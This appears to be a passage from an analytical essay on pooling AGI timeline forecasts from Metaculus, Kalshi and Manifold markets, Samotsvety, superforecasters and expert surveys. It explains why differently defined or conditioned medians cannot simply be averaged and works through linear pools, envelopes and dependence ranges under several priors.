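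Metaculus no longer uses the points it ranked users by at the time. Its newer Peer scores compare a forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's. A forecaster who copies the plain average of the others' forecasts still can't score below zero on a yes-or-no question, because of the linear pool's guarantee on log loss.

How much forecasters copy each other is less clear. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found that Metaculus users tended to submit the median, even after allowing for their fondness for multiples of five, but found little sign of herding overall. It looked at yes-or-no questions with shorter timescales than AGI forecasts. AGI forecasters may wait decades for their scores, which gives them less reason to copy for points but also less reason to do their own research.

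### Why the latest dates can't simply be averaged

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus' median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. In July, the median had been October 2032. Neither median reflects anything users learned from METR's report on Anthropic, which came out in November.

Goodheart Labs' public dashboard combines forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. The table compares recent figures. The mirror market is a prediction market with the same title and criteria as the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

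| Source | Date of figure | Published figure | Event or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | Passing several tests, including robotics |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | 25% by September 2026, 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 | Passing an easier set of tests |
| Mirror market | 2025 | Mean of 2036 | Same as Metaculus, general AI |
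| Goodheart Labs dashboard | May 2026 | Median of 2031, 80% interval of 2027–2043 | Differs between platforms |
| AI Impacts survey | Latest round | 50% by 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | Median of 2050 | Assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |

The forecast for weakly general AI put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some users may have thought that an existing system qualified and that Metaculus had yet to resolve the question. Others may not have updated their old forecasts.

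The average of Metaculus' 2030 and the institute's 2050, 2040, has no clear meaning because the institute's figure leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If a panelist gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, her median date is 2050, then her probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Her median without that assumption is the later date by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5%. We can't make this correction for a whole panel by multiplying one median by another, because the panelist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

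Even if both groups were forecasting the same event with no conditions, their medians wouldn't be enough to calculate a linear pool. Suppose we give the two equal weights and treat the institute's figure as a 50% probability by 2050. In November 2030, Metaculus is at 50% and the institute's experts could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, so the pool is at most 50%. By 2050, Metaculus is above 75% and the experts are at 50%, so the pool is at least 62.5%. The pooled median could be almost any date from November 2030 to 2050. To find it, we would need the experts' probabilities for the years in between.

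The mirror market covers the same event as the Metaculus question but displays a mean rather than a median. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and a 1.7% probability of AGI arriving after 2199. That 1.7% alone would make the mean about three years later than if the same probability were placed at the median. A market mean of 2036 and a Metaculus median of 2030 might therefore describe nearly the same beliefs. Traders can also read the Metaculus forecast before they trade, so a dashboard that averaged the two would be close to counting one forecast twice.

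Even within one panel, the definition of AGI can affect a forecast as much as the date does. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of about 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% probability that AI able to cheaply and fully replace human labour, or transform the world to a comparable degree, would exist by 2070. More people answered the second question, and they had no incentive to be accurate, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. But pooling the two answers as forecasts of "AGI" would combine forecasts of very different events.

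### Three forecasts of a similar event

The three most comparable forecasts in these sources date from late 2022 and early 2023 and address whether AGI will arrive by 2050. They are now out of date, but they give us real numbers for calculating an average, an envelope and a dependence range.

- Metaculus gave this a probability of 0.63 in October 2022.
- Samotsvety gave it 0.63 in January 2023. Epoch's refit of the same eight people's forecasts gave 0.60, so the choice of curve and pooling rule is worth about three percentage points.
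- The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 in October 2022, and 80,000 Hours puts their 25% date at 2048. If they spread their probability evenly between those dates, they were at about 0.29 by 2050.

We have to assume the three events are the same. 80,000 Hours lists them that way, and all three require an AI to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person. But Metaculus also required robotic abilities, the tournament required the system to learn an Atari game quickly, and Samotsvety required it to match a very able person who could consult experts. We also have to ignore the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which came after the first and third forecasts but before the second.

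With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.52 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.51. The envelope of the three group forecasts runs from 0.29 to 0.63, which is narrower than the envelope of the individual forecasts in those groups would be. None of these results requires further assumptions.

Calculating the dependence range requires a prior, and none of the groups published one. The semi-informative priors model, which was designed to provide a starting point, gives a 0.11 probability of AGI by 2050, and Epoch's average of all five models gives 0.27. The table uses both as priors, along with 0.50 for comparison. It also shows the result if Samotsvety's forecast adds no information to Metaculus's. That assumption is extreme but has some basis, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus. The ranges use a dependence bound of a = 2.

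| | Prior of 0.11 | Prior of 0.27 | Prior of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Range around three sources | 0.95–0.997 | 0.68–0.97 | 0.23–0.83 |
| Samotsvety adds nothing to Metaculus | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Range around two sources | 0.58–0.96 | 0.32–0.88 | 0.15–0.74 |

The pooled probability depends more on the prior than on how the forecasts are grouped. With a prior of 0.11, even the superforecasters' 0.29 is evidence for AGI by 2050, so combining three separate sources makes AGI by then nearly certain. The same 0.29 is evidence against AGI by 2050 if the prior is 0.50.

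Alternatively, the superforecasters may have already known what the other two groups knew and remained unconvinced, in which case the right answer would be 0.29. This is conceivable because the team summary cited Metaculus, although Samotsvety's January forecast came too late for the superforecasters to have seen it. With three sources and a prior of 0.27, the range includes 0.29 only if a is at least 4.6, and when a is 4.6 the range also includes 0.99.

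Each of these forecasts is also an average or median of several people's forecasts, a weakness that no choice of a or prior can repair. If the 314 people behind the Metaculus forecast had separate evidence, the community's 0.63 already understated their combined evidence. The envelope and the two averages at least accurately describe what the groups published.

Repeating the exercise with forecasts from late 2026 would require at least two groups to forecast the same event at about the same time and publish probabilities for the same years, including the probability that AGI never arrives. Calculating a dependence range would also require them to state their priors. Metaculus comes closest to meeting the first two requirements because it publishes a whole probability curve for a fixed event. The Forecasting Research Institute could make its panel's forecasts comparable by asking the Metaculus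 question in the same words and without conditioning on AGI arriving before 2100.
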